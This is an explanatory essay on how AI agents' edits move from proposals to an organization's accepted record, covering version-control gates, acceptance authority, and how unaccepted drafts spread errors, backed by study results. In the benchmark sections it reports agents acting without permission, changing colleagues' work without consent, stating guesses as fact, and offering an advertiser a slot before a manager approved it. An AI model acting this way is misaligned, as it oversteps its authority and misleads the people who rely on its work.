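# How Agent-Produced Work Becomes an Organization's Accepted Record

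## From an agent's edit to the accepted record

Every organization depends on written material that its members treat as settled, such as source code, policies, price lists and customer files. People, or simple scripts they wrote, used to make nearly all the changes to this material, but AI agents now make a growing share. An agent here is a program in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. It can fix a bug, reword a policy or update a database entry unsupervised. The result may look exactly like finished work, but whether the organization has adopted it depends on who had the right to adopt it and which changes the software allowed.

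A *proposal* is an edit that an agent or a person has produced but that nobody with authority has yet accepted. The *accepted record*, which some researchers call the authoritative state, is the version of the code, document or data that the organization treats as binding and that other people and programs rely on. A *gate* is a system-enforced rule that a proposal must satisfy before it enters the accepted record. A staff handbook's request for a second opinion is not a gate, because an employee or an agent can ignore it and the edit will still go through. *Acceptance authority* is the recognized right to accept or refuse a change and to answer for any risk that remains in it. Someone can have the password needed to make a change without having this authority.

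Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, divide the route from an agent's edit to the accepted record into three steps: proposal, authorized acceptance, and versioned commit. Their framework is theoretical and not yet tested in the field, but the steps will be familiar to anyone who has worked under ordinary change management. In their running example, a shop's order system uses the single status "cancelled" both when a customer calls off an order and when the system closes one because payment never arrived. Somebody proposes splitting the status in two. However sensible, the change remains a proposal until the people responsible for orders and for payments each accept the part that falls to them. The new definition then enters the record as version 4, replacing version 3.

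The version number matters because other work is under way at the same time. An agent updating the shop's customer app from version 3 now has to fetch the new definition and plan again, and it can only find that out if the record shows which version is in force. Wang and Liu propose that each entry list its content, who proposed it, who accepted it, its version, when it took effect, and a rule for what happens to dependent work when it changes. They also distinguish information that people can share from information that binds them. A note can be accurate and copied by half the company's agents but still have no authority over anyone's work.

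### Where people and agents work together

Much of this happens in shared workspaces. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for such spaces, defines a workspace as a bounded area with a list of members, a set of tasks, the resulting drafts and decisions, the policies that apply, and a log of what happened. Members can be people, agents or other software services, and may have different levels of authority.

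Commercial products already work roughly like this. In Notion, a widely used application for company documents and databases, a team can set up Custom Agents. These agents run on a schedule or in response to events, such as someone adding a page to a database or commenting on a page. They read the pages they have access to and can update records, file bug reports or send messages. An activity log shows what triggered each run and what the agent did.

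According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, an agent's creator chooses which pages and databases it can use and whether it can view, comment on or edit them. The agent inherits no permissions from its creator or from the person talking to it, so the agent and that person can have different rights to view and edit the same document. For example, an employee can ask a budget agent about figures in finance documents that the employee has no permission to open.

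Shahid and colleagues describe an invented but realistic refund case that shows the whole sequence, with different parties drafting, approving and carrying out the decision. An agent looks up a customer's order history, drafts a reply and proposes a credit. The amount exceeds a company policy limit, so the case goes to a human reviewer, who rewrites part of the message and changes the sum. The new sum crosses a second limit, so a second reviewer has to join the decision. Once both approve, a different agent pays out the credit.

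### The parts of version control

Programmers were using version control to handle much of this long before agents arrived. Version control is software that saves successive versions of a set of files, so that people can compare them and return to earlier ones. The dominant system is Git, and GitHub is the best-known site for hosting Git projects. Most of the definitions below come from GitHub's glossary.

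A *repository* holds a project's files and their history. A *commit* is a saved change to one or more files. Git gives each commit a unique identifier and records who made it and when. A *branch* is a parallel version of the repository where someone can work without affecting the live version. Most repositories have a branch named "main", and for a team that builds its product from main, that branch is the accepted record. To *merge* is to apply one branch's changes to another.

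A *pull request* is a request to merge. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that each one has a page where reviewers can see the discussion, the commits, the test results and the exact lines that would change. The author can add commits after opening it, so the content can change during review. The *head revision* is the latest commit on the branch and is what a merge would bring in. An author who wants to show unfinished work can mark the pull request as a draft, which prevents it from being merged.

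A pull request becomes an enforced step when it targets a *protected branch*, which the platform lets nobody change unless set rules are met. The settings described in GitHub's *About protected branches* let an administrator demand a certain number of approving reviews or a *required check*, an automated test run that must pass before the merge. A collaborator who tries to merge without the approvals gets an error message, and the branch stays unchanged.

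The word "commit" is ambiguous here. When an agent commits to its own branch in Git, it has only saved a proposal. The third step of Wang and Liu's path, the versioned commit, corresponds to the merge into main. In a database, a commit is the moment when the change takes effect, as the last of the three examples below shows.

### Three small edits

Suppose an online shop rounds a discount the wrong way, and a programmer assigns the bug to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in a temporary environment where it can read and edit the code and run tests. Each session lasts at most 59 minutes. The agent commits its work to a branch and can open one pull request for the task.

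So far, the agent's fix is only a proposal. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person has looked at them and clicked a button, because the workflows may have access to secrets. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that the approval of the programmer who gave Copilot the task does not count, so somebody else must approve too. The fix becomes binding when the pull request merges, not when the tests pass or a reviewer approves it. A team can set GitHub to merge automatically once every requirement is met, so the last approval and the merge may be moments apart. Customers may not notice anything until the shop releases the new version, but after the merge, every programmer and agent who starts from main builds on the corrected code.

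The second edit is to a paragraph in the shop's travel policy. An agent changes the amount above which an employee needs a manager's permission, lowering it from $500 to $300. If the policy is a Google document and the edit arrives as a suggestion, the process resembles a small pull request. The new figure appears in another color, the old one is crossed out, and the document's owner gets an email. The original text remains in force until the owner accepts the suggestion. Google then replaces the old wording with the new, and the policy changes at that point, assuming the company treats this document, rather than a signed copy stored elsewhere, as the policy.

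In ordinary editing mode, the same edit puts the $300 limit in force for the next employee who opens the page, although nobody has decided to adopt it. Dunnette (2018), in *Version control to Major Tom*, a Google post about the company's office tools, rightly presented automatic saving as a relief because nobody has to wonder any longer whether they have the latest version open. But the latest version is whatever the last editor typed. Someone can restore the old figure from the version history later, but only if someone notices the change.

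For the third edit, an agent changes the price of a kettle from $40 to $35 in the shop's product database. In PostgreSQL, a common open-source database, a program can open a transaction with BEGIN, make its changes, and then keep them with COMMIT or cancel them with ROLLBACK. Without BEGIN, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. The new price then takes effect immediately, and if the website reads its prices from that table, the next customer pays $35. An explicit transaction gives the agent a chance to catch its own mistake before committing, but the same session usually issues both the change and the COMMIT, so nobody else gets a chance to reject the change.

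In many document and database tools, then, saving an edit also accepts it, so the three steps become one. Whoever gave the agent permission to edit made the only real decision, and in effect accepted all its later edits in advance, probably without thinking of it that way. The saved result also doesn't always help to reconstruct what happened. Shahid and colleagues point out that when a person corrects an agent's draft, the system may keep only the final text, with no record of what the person changed or why.

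### Seeing, applying, approving and answering

"Access" covers at least four abilities that people often treat as one: seeing a change, applying it, approving it, and answering for it. The permissions in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* separate some of these. GitHub has five standard roles, which fall into three groups for our purposes.

| Action | Read, Triage | Write, Maintain | Admin |
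|---|---|---|---|
| See the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment in a review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve a pull request that needs reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Merge a pull request | No | Yes | Yes |
| Merge into a protected branch with no approving review | No | No | Yes |

Where a repository requires reviews, someone with the Read role can review a change but can't approve it, however detailed and correct the review is. The Write role lets someone both approve a change, which expresses a judgment about it, and merge it, which moves it into the record. Administrators can merge a change that nobody has approved, because GitHub's branch protection rules don't apply to them by default. A team that wants the rules to apply to administrators has to turn that setting on.

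None of GitHub's dozens of permissions determines who is accountable for the result of a change. The closest is the code owner, a person the team designates for part of the code and whom GitHub automatically asks to review changes to it, but that is still only a role in the review process. The organization decides who has to explain the loss if the discount fix turns out to be wrong in job descriptions, contracts and policies, if it decides this at all. Wang and Liu make the same distinction. A repository administrator may be able to merge code without having the authority to accept the business or safety risk, while a compliance officer may have that authority but no credentials to deploy anything. They treat technical permission as evidence of authority, but not as sufficient evidence by itself.

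The Linux kernel has unusually explicit rules about who is responsible for AI-generated code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add that line, because only a human can legally give the certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution, even if an agent wrote every line. The maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel then decide whether to accept the change.

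Most of what follows concerns code, because software has by far the most developed gates and supplies most of the evidence on how well gates work. Part of the reason is that version control keeps proposals on separate branches and records dated commits, reviews and merges, which researchers can count. A policy page whose edits are saved automatically gives researchers much less to study.

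## Who has the authority to accept a change

A programmer who calls a change "done" may mean any of three states that Wang and Liu distinguish. A change is a *candidate* once an agent or a person has produced something that others can evaluate. It becomes *eligible* when it meets a set of engineering conditions, and *accepted* when everyone whose consent the organization requires has agreed to bear the remaining risk. Only an accepted change may alter the record, so candidates and eligible changes are still proposals.

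### Six reasons to turn a candidate away

A candidate is eligible if none of six disqualifying conditions, R1 to R6, applies to it. The examples below use the order-status change, which gives a separate status, "expired", to unpaid orders that the system closes.

| Condition | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1: intent | The goal, its limits or a key meaning is still undecided | Nobody has decided what happens when a payment arrives after the order has expired |
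| R2: delegation | The agent went beyond its authority, task or budget | An agent assigned to the order code also edits refund records |
| R3: provenance | Nobody can trace the change's origin, dependencies or production | Nobody can link part of the code to the agent run that produced it |
| R4: evidence | An important claim lacks sufficient evidence | The team has decided how to treat late payments, but no test covers one |
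| R5: integration | The plans for release, monitoring or recovery are inadequate | The team has no way back if older versions of the customer app fail on the new status |
| R6: responsibility | A required decision-maker or route to a decision is missing, invalid or without legitimate authority | Nobody holds valid authority over payment risks |

Software can check much of R2, R3 and R5. R1 and R4 often need professional judgment, and R6 requires someone to determine who holds formal authority. An agent can help with these checks on its own change, but it can't accept the change.

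Let *x* be the change and *K* the set of people or roles whose acceptance is mandatory for it. The rule is then:

$$\text{Eligible}(x) \iff \bigwedge_{i=1}^{6} \neg R_i$$

$$\text{Accepted}(x) \iff \text{Eligible}(x) \land \bigwedge_{k \in K} \text{Accept}_k(x)$$

The sign ¬ means "not". The large symbol means "and", repeated for each of the six conditions in the first line and for every member of *K* in the second. Each term is either true or false, so a single missing acceptance keeps the change out of the record. A lack of evidence also keeps it out, even if every member accepts the change. Eligibility holds only for the version of the record that the team checked the change against, so the team has to check again if a relevant fact has changed since.

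### Responsibility anchors

Wang and Liu call each member of *K* a *responsibility anchor*, meaning a person or institutional role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk for a whole system or one area of it. A product owner or security owner qualifies only if the role really includes the right to reject that risk.

An organization has a *single-center* structure if one anchor can make the final decision for the whole system and overrule everyone else without first changing the rules. It has a *multi-anchor* structure if at least two anchors each hold a right of acceptance that the others can't take away under normal rules. The structure doesn't depend on the organization's size. A founder who goes from one coding agent to twenty and hires contractors to review the output still runs a single-center organization. Two engineers form a multi-anchor organization if each has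 an independent veto over part of the system.

The structure describes the organization as a whole, while *K* describes a particular change. A multi-anchor shop may need only its product owner to accept a change to how the checkout page looks. The order-status change needs one acceptance, the founder's, in a founder-run shop, but two in a shop where orders and payments are independent areas.

### A missing acceptance and a missing owner

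Take the shop with independent areas, and suppose that the order-status change has passed all six checks. The Order owner has accepted it and the Payment owner has not. Here *K* = {Order, Payment}, one of the two terms is false, and the change stays out of the record. Wang and Liu call this state "acceptance pending". Nothing need be wrong with the change or with the organization. The Payment owner may simply not have read it yet. (In the formula, false covers both silence and refusal, so a practical system would have to record a refusal separately.)

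Now suppose the Payment owner left the company last month and nobody has taken over the role. The change then fails under R6 and isn't even eligible, although the code and tests are the same as before. The two cases could look identical on a dashboard, since both would show a change waiting for Payment.

The two cases need different remedies. In the first, somebody can send a reminder, answer the Payment owner's questions or revise the change. In the second, there is nobody to remind, and more tests or another reviewer won't help, so management has to appoint a new owner or change the rules about who decides. If the Order owner signs for both areas to avoid a delay, the company loses its independent check on payments.

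Some platforms handle the vacancy in the opposite way. GitLab is a competitor of GitHub that calls pull requests merge requests. According to its *Merge request approvals*, GitLab marks an approval rule as "Auto approved" when nobody can satisfy it, for example because the rule has no eligible approver. This stops an outdated rule from blocking work forever, but it turns an R6 failure into an approval. In *Approval Rules*, a GitLab feature request, a user reports that their organization automatically removes inactive accounts, which can leave a rule with no approvers and let unauthorized changes through. The user asked for an option to send such cases to a default group of owners instead.

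### Working out who really holds authority

To apply the model, an organization has to know who its anchors are, and job titles are a poor guide. Wang and Liu recommend three sources of evidence:

- Written rules, such as job descriptions, contracts, policies and approval matrices.
- Technical permissions, including who can merge, deploy or roll back a change.
- Actual practice, meaning who accepts, rejects and overrides changes in ordinary work.

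An organization's written policy, repository settings and everyday practice can disagree about who has the authority to accept a change. For example, a shop's policy might make the head of payments responsible for payment risk, while the repository is set up to request a senior engineer's approval and the team lead merges whatever is ready on most days. Wang and Liu say the organization should record the conflict rather than pick one of the three as the real authority. They hold that no valid route to acceptance exists until somebody resolves the conflict. Until then, changes in that area can't count as cleanly eligible.

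A company that applied this rule strictly, treating every mismatch between designated owners and actual practice as an R6 failure, might have to halt many of its projects. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025), a study of code-owner files on GitHub, found that designated owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files. The owners also often differed from the people who had contributed most of the code. That difference can be deliberate, since the person who writes code need not be the one who answers for it, but the low participation suggests that practice often departs from the configured rule. Deciding who can accept changes once for each area, starting with areas like payments where a wrong decision does the most harm, seems more workable than reopening the question for every change.

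### Matrices, boards and code-owner files

Many organizations assign responsibility with a RACI matrix, a table that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. Wang and Liu object that such a table may not show whether one person can override another's final decision. The matrix can list the Payment owner as accountable for payment changes even if the chief technology officer can overrule that owner at will. Under their definition, this would still be a single-center organization.

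A change advisory board is a group, usually from outside the team that wrote the change, that reviews changes before release. Whether it is an anchor depends on whether anyone can ordinarily overrule it. Boards have a poor record of catching errors. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a Google research program on software delivery, reports that external approval slowed teams down and that the program found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. People far from a change may not understand its effects, and slow approval encourages larger, riskier releases. The data date from 2019, before coding agents, and concern failure rates, not who has the right to accept a risk. DORA still gives boards a say in trade-offs between business risk and time to market, which is close to what an anchor decides.

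A code-owner file comes closest of the three to an enforced version of *K*, because an administrator can require an owner's approval before a merge. But according to GitHub's *About code owners*, when a line of the file lists several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. If order statuses are defined in a single file, and the code-owner file lists both the Order and Payment owners for it, either can approve a change alone, even though the formula requires both. Owners also need write access, so a compliance officer who can't edit code can't be a code owner.

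GitLab's ordinary approval rules come closer to the model. *Merge request approval rules* describes how a project can have several required rules and can let managers approve changes without permission to push code. One rule for Order and another for Payment would reproduce the two-owner case, provided nobody belongs to both groups, because one person's approval counts toward every rule that person belongs to. The project also has to stop authors from editing the approval rules on their own merge requests, since an author could otherwise remove the Payment owner's independent veto by deleting the Payment rule.

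### Testing the model

Wang and Liu say the order-status case illustrates their untested theory but does not validate it. They predict that among organizations of similar headcount and system size, how final authority is distributed should still help explain how long acceptance takes, how sure the organization can be of its changes, or how well it copes when someone leaves. If it explains none of these, they would narrow or drop that part of the theory.

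Some indirect evidence supports separating eligibility from acceptance. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) evaluates a system at a large software company. Agents draft design documents but never commit them to the main branch. Automated checks look for errors such as references to components that don't exist, and people in two roles must then approve each draft. The agent-written documents scored 89% on average on a quality scale, against 58% for older documents written by hand. Yet none of the 13 practitioners who tried the system fully trusted the diagrams it produced, and 11 rejected any agent output that no human had reviewed. Their doubts concerned things the scale didn't measure, such as whether the design was sound. The study covered one company, where the first author also worked, and didn't compare ways of distributing authority.

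Interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) are consistent with the idea that who must accept a change should depend on what the change is. Several interviewees said agents had wide authority in some parts of their organization and little in others. One described language models reviewing code written by other language models, while people kept control of the architecture.

Eligibility and acceptance are harder to separate than the formula suggests. R4 applies when a claim lacks "sufficient" evidence, but how much is sufficient depends partly on how much risk the owner will accept. A Payment owner might accept an untested case that happens twice a year and costs the shop $10 each time. In the model, the change fails R4 before it reaches that owner, unless the owner has already set a lower standard of evidence. Wang and Liu let anchors set minimum standards for their own areas,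 which helps, but part of the acceptance decision then happens in the eligibility check.

The model also leaves out quorums, substitute approvers, conditional acceptance and emergency overrides. A quorum is easy enough to add. If any two of five security specialists may accept a change, the organization can check that at least two have accepted it, much as a GitLab rule can require a set number of approvals from a group.

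Emergencies are harder to handle. If payments stop working at 3 a.m. and the Payment owner is asleep, the formula keeps the repair out of the record, like any other change. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on authorization, allows a lower threshold under time pressure if the organization records what it relaxed, why, until when, and whether anyone approved the action afterwards. DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. That would reduce overrides but wouldn't help when the owner can't be reached.

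Finally, the model assumes that only people and institutions can accept risk. This matches current regulation, which assigns duties to people, companies and public authorities. Wang and Liu leave open whether the law might one day treat AI systems as legal persons. The Linux kernel project similarly allows only humans to sign off on code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces this rule to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where human accountability for every patch was non-negotiable.

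The assumption is sensible as long as an agent can't pay damages or be dismissed. But it can hide who is deciding. If an agent approves every change while the policy names a manager as the approver, practice doesn't match the written rules, and by the model's own standard there is no valid route to acceptance. The company can either stop the agent from approving changes or write down which decisions it has delegated to the agent.

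### Accepting low-risk changes in advance

IT departments have long delegated authority in this way. ITIL, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, distinguishes standard, normal and emergency changes. Continuous Delivery (2010), a website on software release practices, explained that a normal change is reviewed individually, while a standard change is low-risk and authorized in advance. *Change Management*, Metro State University's guide for its IT staff, says a standard change needs a defined trigger, well-known and proven steps, authority given beforehand and, usually, low risk.

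The main argument for extending this to agents is that human attention is limited. Wang and Liu themselves warn that requiring a person to approve every important action can cause bottlenecks and rubber-stamping, and they would pre-authorize known, low-risk, reversible operations such as collecting logs. DORA also considers it a mistake to send all changes through the same process, because reviewers then have less time for those that need close attention. A Payment owner who has approved forty price corrections in one morning may not notice that the next change alters how refunds work.

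Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the permitted area a *delegation envelope*. An action falls inside it only if it fits the task, rests on permitted evidence, follows a permitted method and lies within the agent's authority. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin class if the fare difference stays below a cap. Near the cap, it must ask first, and it may not buy a ticket or alter an international trip without approval. When the agent can only estimate whether an action qualifies, more serious actions require a higher probability of qualifying. This framework is also untested.

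In the order-status model, *Accept* records a decision about one change. Advance acceptance fits this model only if the organization treats a standing rule as the owner's decision on every change that meets its terms. The owner remains responsible for those changes, including those nobody reviewed. This differs from giving an agent edit access because the owner has chosen which risks to take.

Limits on single actions are not enough, because small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the shop lets an agent cut any price by up to 5%. Ten such cuts would take a $40 kettle down to about $24. Armesto and Kolb therefore add limits on whole sequences of actions. These can cover cumulative risk and stop one party from both drafting and approving a payment. The shop could set a maximum total price reduction per month.

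The agent shouldn't write these limits. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate, and revisit the policy as conditions change. For delegation between agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes stating beforehand whether an agent may delegate and how far, since it could create more sub-agents than any person could review. Permission also has to be revocable because, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can still have legitimate access after the evidence that justified its authority has gone out of date.

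Standing rules can also fail by putting off decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which users wrote rules for an agent. They mostly chose "ask", so the agent sent decisions back to them while it worked, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. A rule saves attention only if it settles something in advance, as a monthly cap on price cuts does.

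The number of edited lines is a poor basis for deciding which changes agents may accept. The order-status change may add one value and a few conditions to the code, but it also affects refunds, older versions of the customer app and sales statistics. A shop that let agents accept every change under twenty lines might let this one through. A rule based on what a change affects and how easily the shop could undo it would send this one to the Order and Payment owners.

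## How visible but unaccepted work spreads errors

The conditions for acceptance can keep a bad change out of the record, but they don't stop people and agents from reading the change while it is pending. In most workspaces, anyone with access can find a draft, open it and copy from it. Agents do this often because many search the company's files before starting a task.

Suppose the online shop's purchasing agent saves a note listing the supplier's new wholesale price for the kettle as $12. The agent has misread the quote, which gives $12 for a smaller model and $21 for the kettle. Nobody has accepted or rejected the figure.

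### From a draft to an apparent fact

A pricing agent planning a sale searches the workspace for the cost of the kettle and finds the note. The search tool ranks results by how well they match the query, so an unaccepted note can easily appear first. Nothing in the note marks it as a draft, and a checked price list would use much the same words. The pricing agent proposes a sale price of $25 and projects a margin of $13 per kettle, but the real margin is $4.

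Over the next few days, a budget agent copies the $12 into a forecast, a marketing agent plans a promotion around it, and a stock agent uses it to decide how many kettles to order. An employee who doubts the figure and looks for other evidence finds several documents that seem to confirm it, though all of them rely on the same misread quote.

Wang and Liu use the term *unauthorized truth* for this failure, in which people or agents treat an unaccepted proposal as an authoritative fact. They list it separately from stale context, where an agent relies on a once-binding fact that a newer version has replaced. Both categories rest on their distinction between retrievable and binding information. Information can also be binding without being retrieved. For example, a supplier contract can bind the whole company even if it sits in a folder that no agent searches.

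*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own stored experience, distinguishes between propagating an error and reproducing it. An error *propagates* when it affects what an agent does next, as it did in the $25 proposal. It is *reproduced* when the agent stores a new memory influenced by the error. If the pricing agent also adds a rule to its guidelines that the shop can afford deep discounts on kettles, it has reproduced the error, and correcting the original note will not remove that rule.

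### What a binding entry has to carry

Wang and Liu's six fields for an entry in the accepted record show what the purchasing note lacks. The table fills in these fields for the order-status definition, using an invented date.

| Field | Order-status definition | Purchasing agent's note |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Cancelled" means the customer called off the order; "expired" means payment never arrived | The kettle's wholesale price is $12 |
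| Proposer | Product team | Purchasing agent |
| Acceptors | Order owner and Payment owner | None |
| Version | 4, replacing 3 | None |
| Effective time | March 1, 9 a.m. | None |
| Invalidation policy | Says how work based on version 3 must respond | None |

Most tools save the content and its author's name. They may also number versions automatically, but a new version number only shows that the text changed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a production service that also tracks who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents. It marks outdated entries as inactive, which would help with stale context. But an entry can be current and have a known origin even though nobody has accepted it, as with the $12 note.

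Wang and Liu apply the six fields selectively, since filling them in for every piece of text would be excessive. They want strict consistency for things like public interfaces, ownership and release status, where two agents working from different versions would do real damage. Exploratory plans and preliminary analyses can be made consistent later, and an agent's scratch notes can stay private. By this standard, the purchasing agent did nothing wrong by recording a provisional price. The problem arose when other agents used it for decisions that needed a binding one.

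### When a binding fact changes

An accepted fact can also cause errors if it changes while other work is under way. When the order-status definition changes from version 3 to version 4, each task in progress needs one or more of six responses, depending on how the change affects it. The examples below for continue, replan, reverify and stop come from Wang and Liu, and the other two are added for illustration.

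| Response | What happens to the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing, because the change doesn't affect it | A backend agent already works from version 4 |
| Mark stale | Exploration may go on, but the result can't become eligible | An agent is sketching a new order page from version 3 |
| Refresh | The agent loads the new definition and keeps its plan | An agent writing a help page needs only to cite the current version |
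| Replan | The agent changes its plan | The customer-app agent had treated every closed order as cancelled, so it refreshes and then replans |
| Reverify | The agent collects its evidence again | An analysis of late payments relied on the old definition |
| Stop | The task ends, because its goal is no longer valid | An agent was sorting old orders into the two statuses, but the data don't show why each order closed |

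This only works if agents record which version each task relies on. The pricing agent has nothing to compare, because the $12 note never had a version and the sale proposal may not mention the note at all. When the purchasing agent corrects the figure to $21, the pricing, budget, marketing and stock agents get no notice. The error would be easier to clean up if the shop had formally accepted the wrong figure.

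Invalidation can also waste work. Wang and Liu warn of an "invalidation storm", in which frequent changes to binding facts force agents to keep redoing the same work. If the shop redefined its order statuses every week, the customer-app agent might never finish. They suggest tracking the precision of invalidation, which is the share of notified tasks that needed to respond, and its recall, which is the share of affected tasks that were notified. If six tasks out of forty depend on the old definition, stopping all forty catches every affected task but wastes the work of the other thirty-four.

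### Experiments that measure spread

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct experimental evidence for the main step in Wang and Liu's account, in which a false entry in a shared store leads to a false answer. In the experiment, teams of six agents shared a store for six rounds. Each agent received some invented source material, read what the others had stored, and proposed claims of its own. An admission policy decided which claims went into the store, where every agent could retrieve them from the next round on. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 configurations on each of four models, three small open ones and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

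When the store held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering model repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 did barely better than the small models. The setup made this result likely, because the answering model had no other source to check and declined to answer whenever the team had stored nothing. An employee or agent with access to the supplier's quote could do better by checking it.

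A competing true claim greatly reduced errors. With one false and one true claim in the store, the answer gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 46. Here the models did differ, with the false value appearing in 60% of answers from the Qwen model but 16% of those from Claude Opus 5. The protection weakened as false claims accumulated, and with three or more beside a single true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing that repetition makes an error look established.

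The evidence that repetition creates new errors is weaker. Li and colleagues also ran the teams without giving the agents access to the shared store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per configuration instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of what they had been writing came after reading the store. But the number of false claims that entered the store only fell from 28 to 27. Reading and restating had mostly added agreement with falsehoods already in the source material. The researchers didn't test whether this extra agreement would help a false claim pass a policy that counts supporting sources. Their agents also didn't base forecasts or prices on stored claims, as the shop's agents do, so the experiment doesn't measure whether errors grow that way.

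Their comparison of admission policies bears on what a gate for shared memory could check:

- A rule that admitted only fresh claims from authoritative types of source, with no contradiction, cut false answers to between 6% and 9%. Other policies that still gave useful answers had 22% to 47%. But when a reworded copy of a false claim carried the label of an official register, the rule let it in, and the share of false answers in those cases was 70%.
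- Rules that required two independent sources rejected word-for-word copies but let most reworded ones through. They also turned away around nine in ten true claims.
- Mem0, a published memory system that merges duplicates, removed a lot of repetition and left the rate of false answers roughly where it was.

In the experiment, even a policy with perfect information about who had copied whom admitted 95% of false claims that came with an independent restatement. Two people can make the same mistake separately, so even a careful count of sources can't replace a decision by someone who knows the facts and takes responsibility for them. None of the policies included such a person, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a named acceptor.

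*MemDoctor* (2026) examines the effects of wrong values in a single agent's memory. In 20 simulated dialogues, altering a stored value raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a harmless edit, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered entry. The increase was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 points when another record or image supported the right answer. The errors were also hard to trace. In two thirds of the cases, the model found nothing wrong when asked to diagnose the problem. Once it had feedback, it mostly attributed the error to how it had composed the answer, because the stored entry appeared to support that answer. The study measures how an error persists and takes effect, but not how it passes from one agent to another.

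In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) counted errors in 1,828 recorded runs of agent teams. Of the 3,044 local errors they found, 17.6% passed unrepaired into later work. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in about 35% of cases, a coordinating agent stepped in for 9.8%, and another team member repaired only 1.4%. Most of the rest were trivial. The 17.6% includes errors that an agent carried forward in its own work, so it isn't a rate of spread between agents. Most of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do better. Still, the carried errors often mattered. When the researchers replayed failed runs with one error repaired, the success rate in four of seven setups was 23 to 46 percentage points higher than in replays with no repair. The other three setups showed no clear effect.

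### Workplace tests that fit the explanation

Two larger studies show agents doing the things that would let a draft spread, without measuring how far anything spread.

In *CoworkerBench* (November 2026), Barres, Mekala and colleagues gave an agent a job for one simulated workday, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by other language models. They tested eleven models in 20 configurations on 100 tasks across 60 occupations, running each task three times. The tasks had 566 checks covering what the agent should or shouldn't do. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, solved 84% of tasks at least once but only 50% all three times. Agents passed 93% of checks on technical matters and 70% of those that depended on other people's roles and rights.

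A language model sorted the failed checks by what the agent had done. In 544 of them, about 9%, the agent had acted without checking or without permission, and in 65 of these it had changed someone else's work without their consent. In another 368, the agent had stated a guess as a fact, which is how an unmarked draft gets into a workspace.

One task shows a proposal turning into something others rely on. The agent, playing a television programming director, had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. In two of three runs, GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, the advertiser's reply treated the slot as available. The agent later wrote that no date was confirmed, but the advertiser already had the offer. The benchmark can't show what would have happened next. Each task lasts a single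 day, and the simulated colleagues coordinate only through the agent or a script, so an error has little chance to spread between them.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) examines agents that work for different people or companies. It covers more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiation, and sorts the failures into 20 types. No agent in any run went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about files, tools and web pages without checking them. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on text that another agent had quoted, without opening any of the four sites.

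Several of their other failure types resemble problems with the six fields. Two parties filed conflicting records of the same event. Final records lost the link to the instruction that had authorized an action. Agents acted on lapsed approvals. In one clear case of spread, an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the rest of the team accepted this, and nobody tried again.

Each agent in this study ran in its own closed environment and could only send messages, so the results don't directly describe a company where everyone can open the same draft. Shekkizhar and colleagues also say that they can show which failures occur but not how often. The agents' habit of not checking still applies to the shop. If the pricing agent won't open the supplier's quote unless something requires it to, the $12 will remain until somebody else opens the quote.

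### Counting the corrections

How much a label could save depends on how readers respond to it, and a small calculation makes this concrete. Assume that the pricing, budget, marketing and stock agents each write one document if they use the $12, and that two further documents build on each of those. If *p* is the share of the four agents that use the figure while it is still unaccepted, the number of items to correct, including the original note, is:

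$$N = 1 + 4p + 8p = 1 + 12p$$

| Arrangement | Assumed behavior | Items to correct |
|---|---|---|
| No label | All four agents use the figure | 13 |
| Label saying "not accepted" | Two of the four use it anyway | 7 |
| Label that also names the acceptor | One uses it before the acceptor replies | 4 |
| The same, with the label carried over to dependent documents | One uses it, and nobody builds on the result | 2 |

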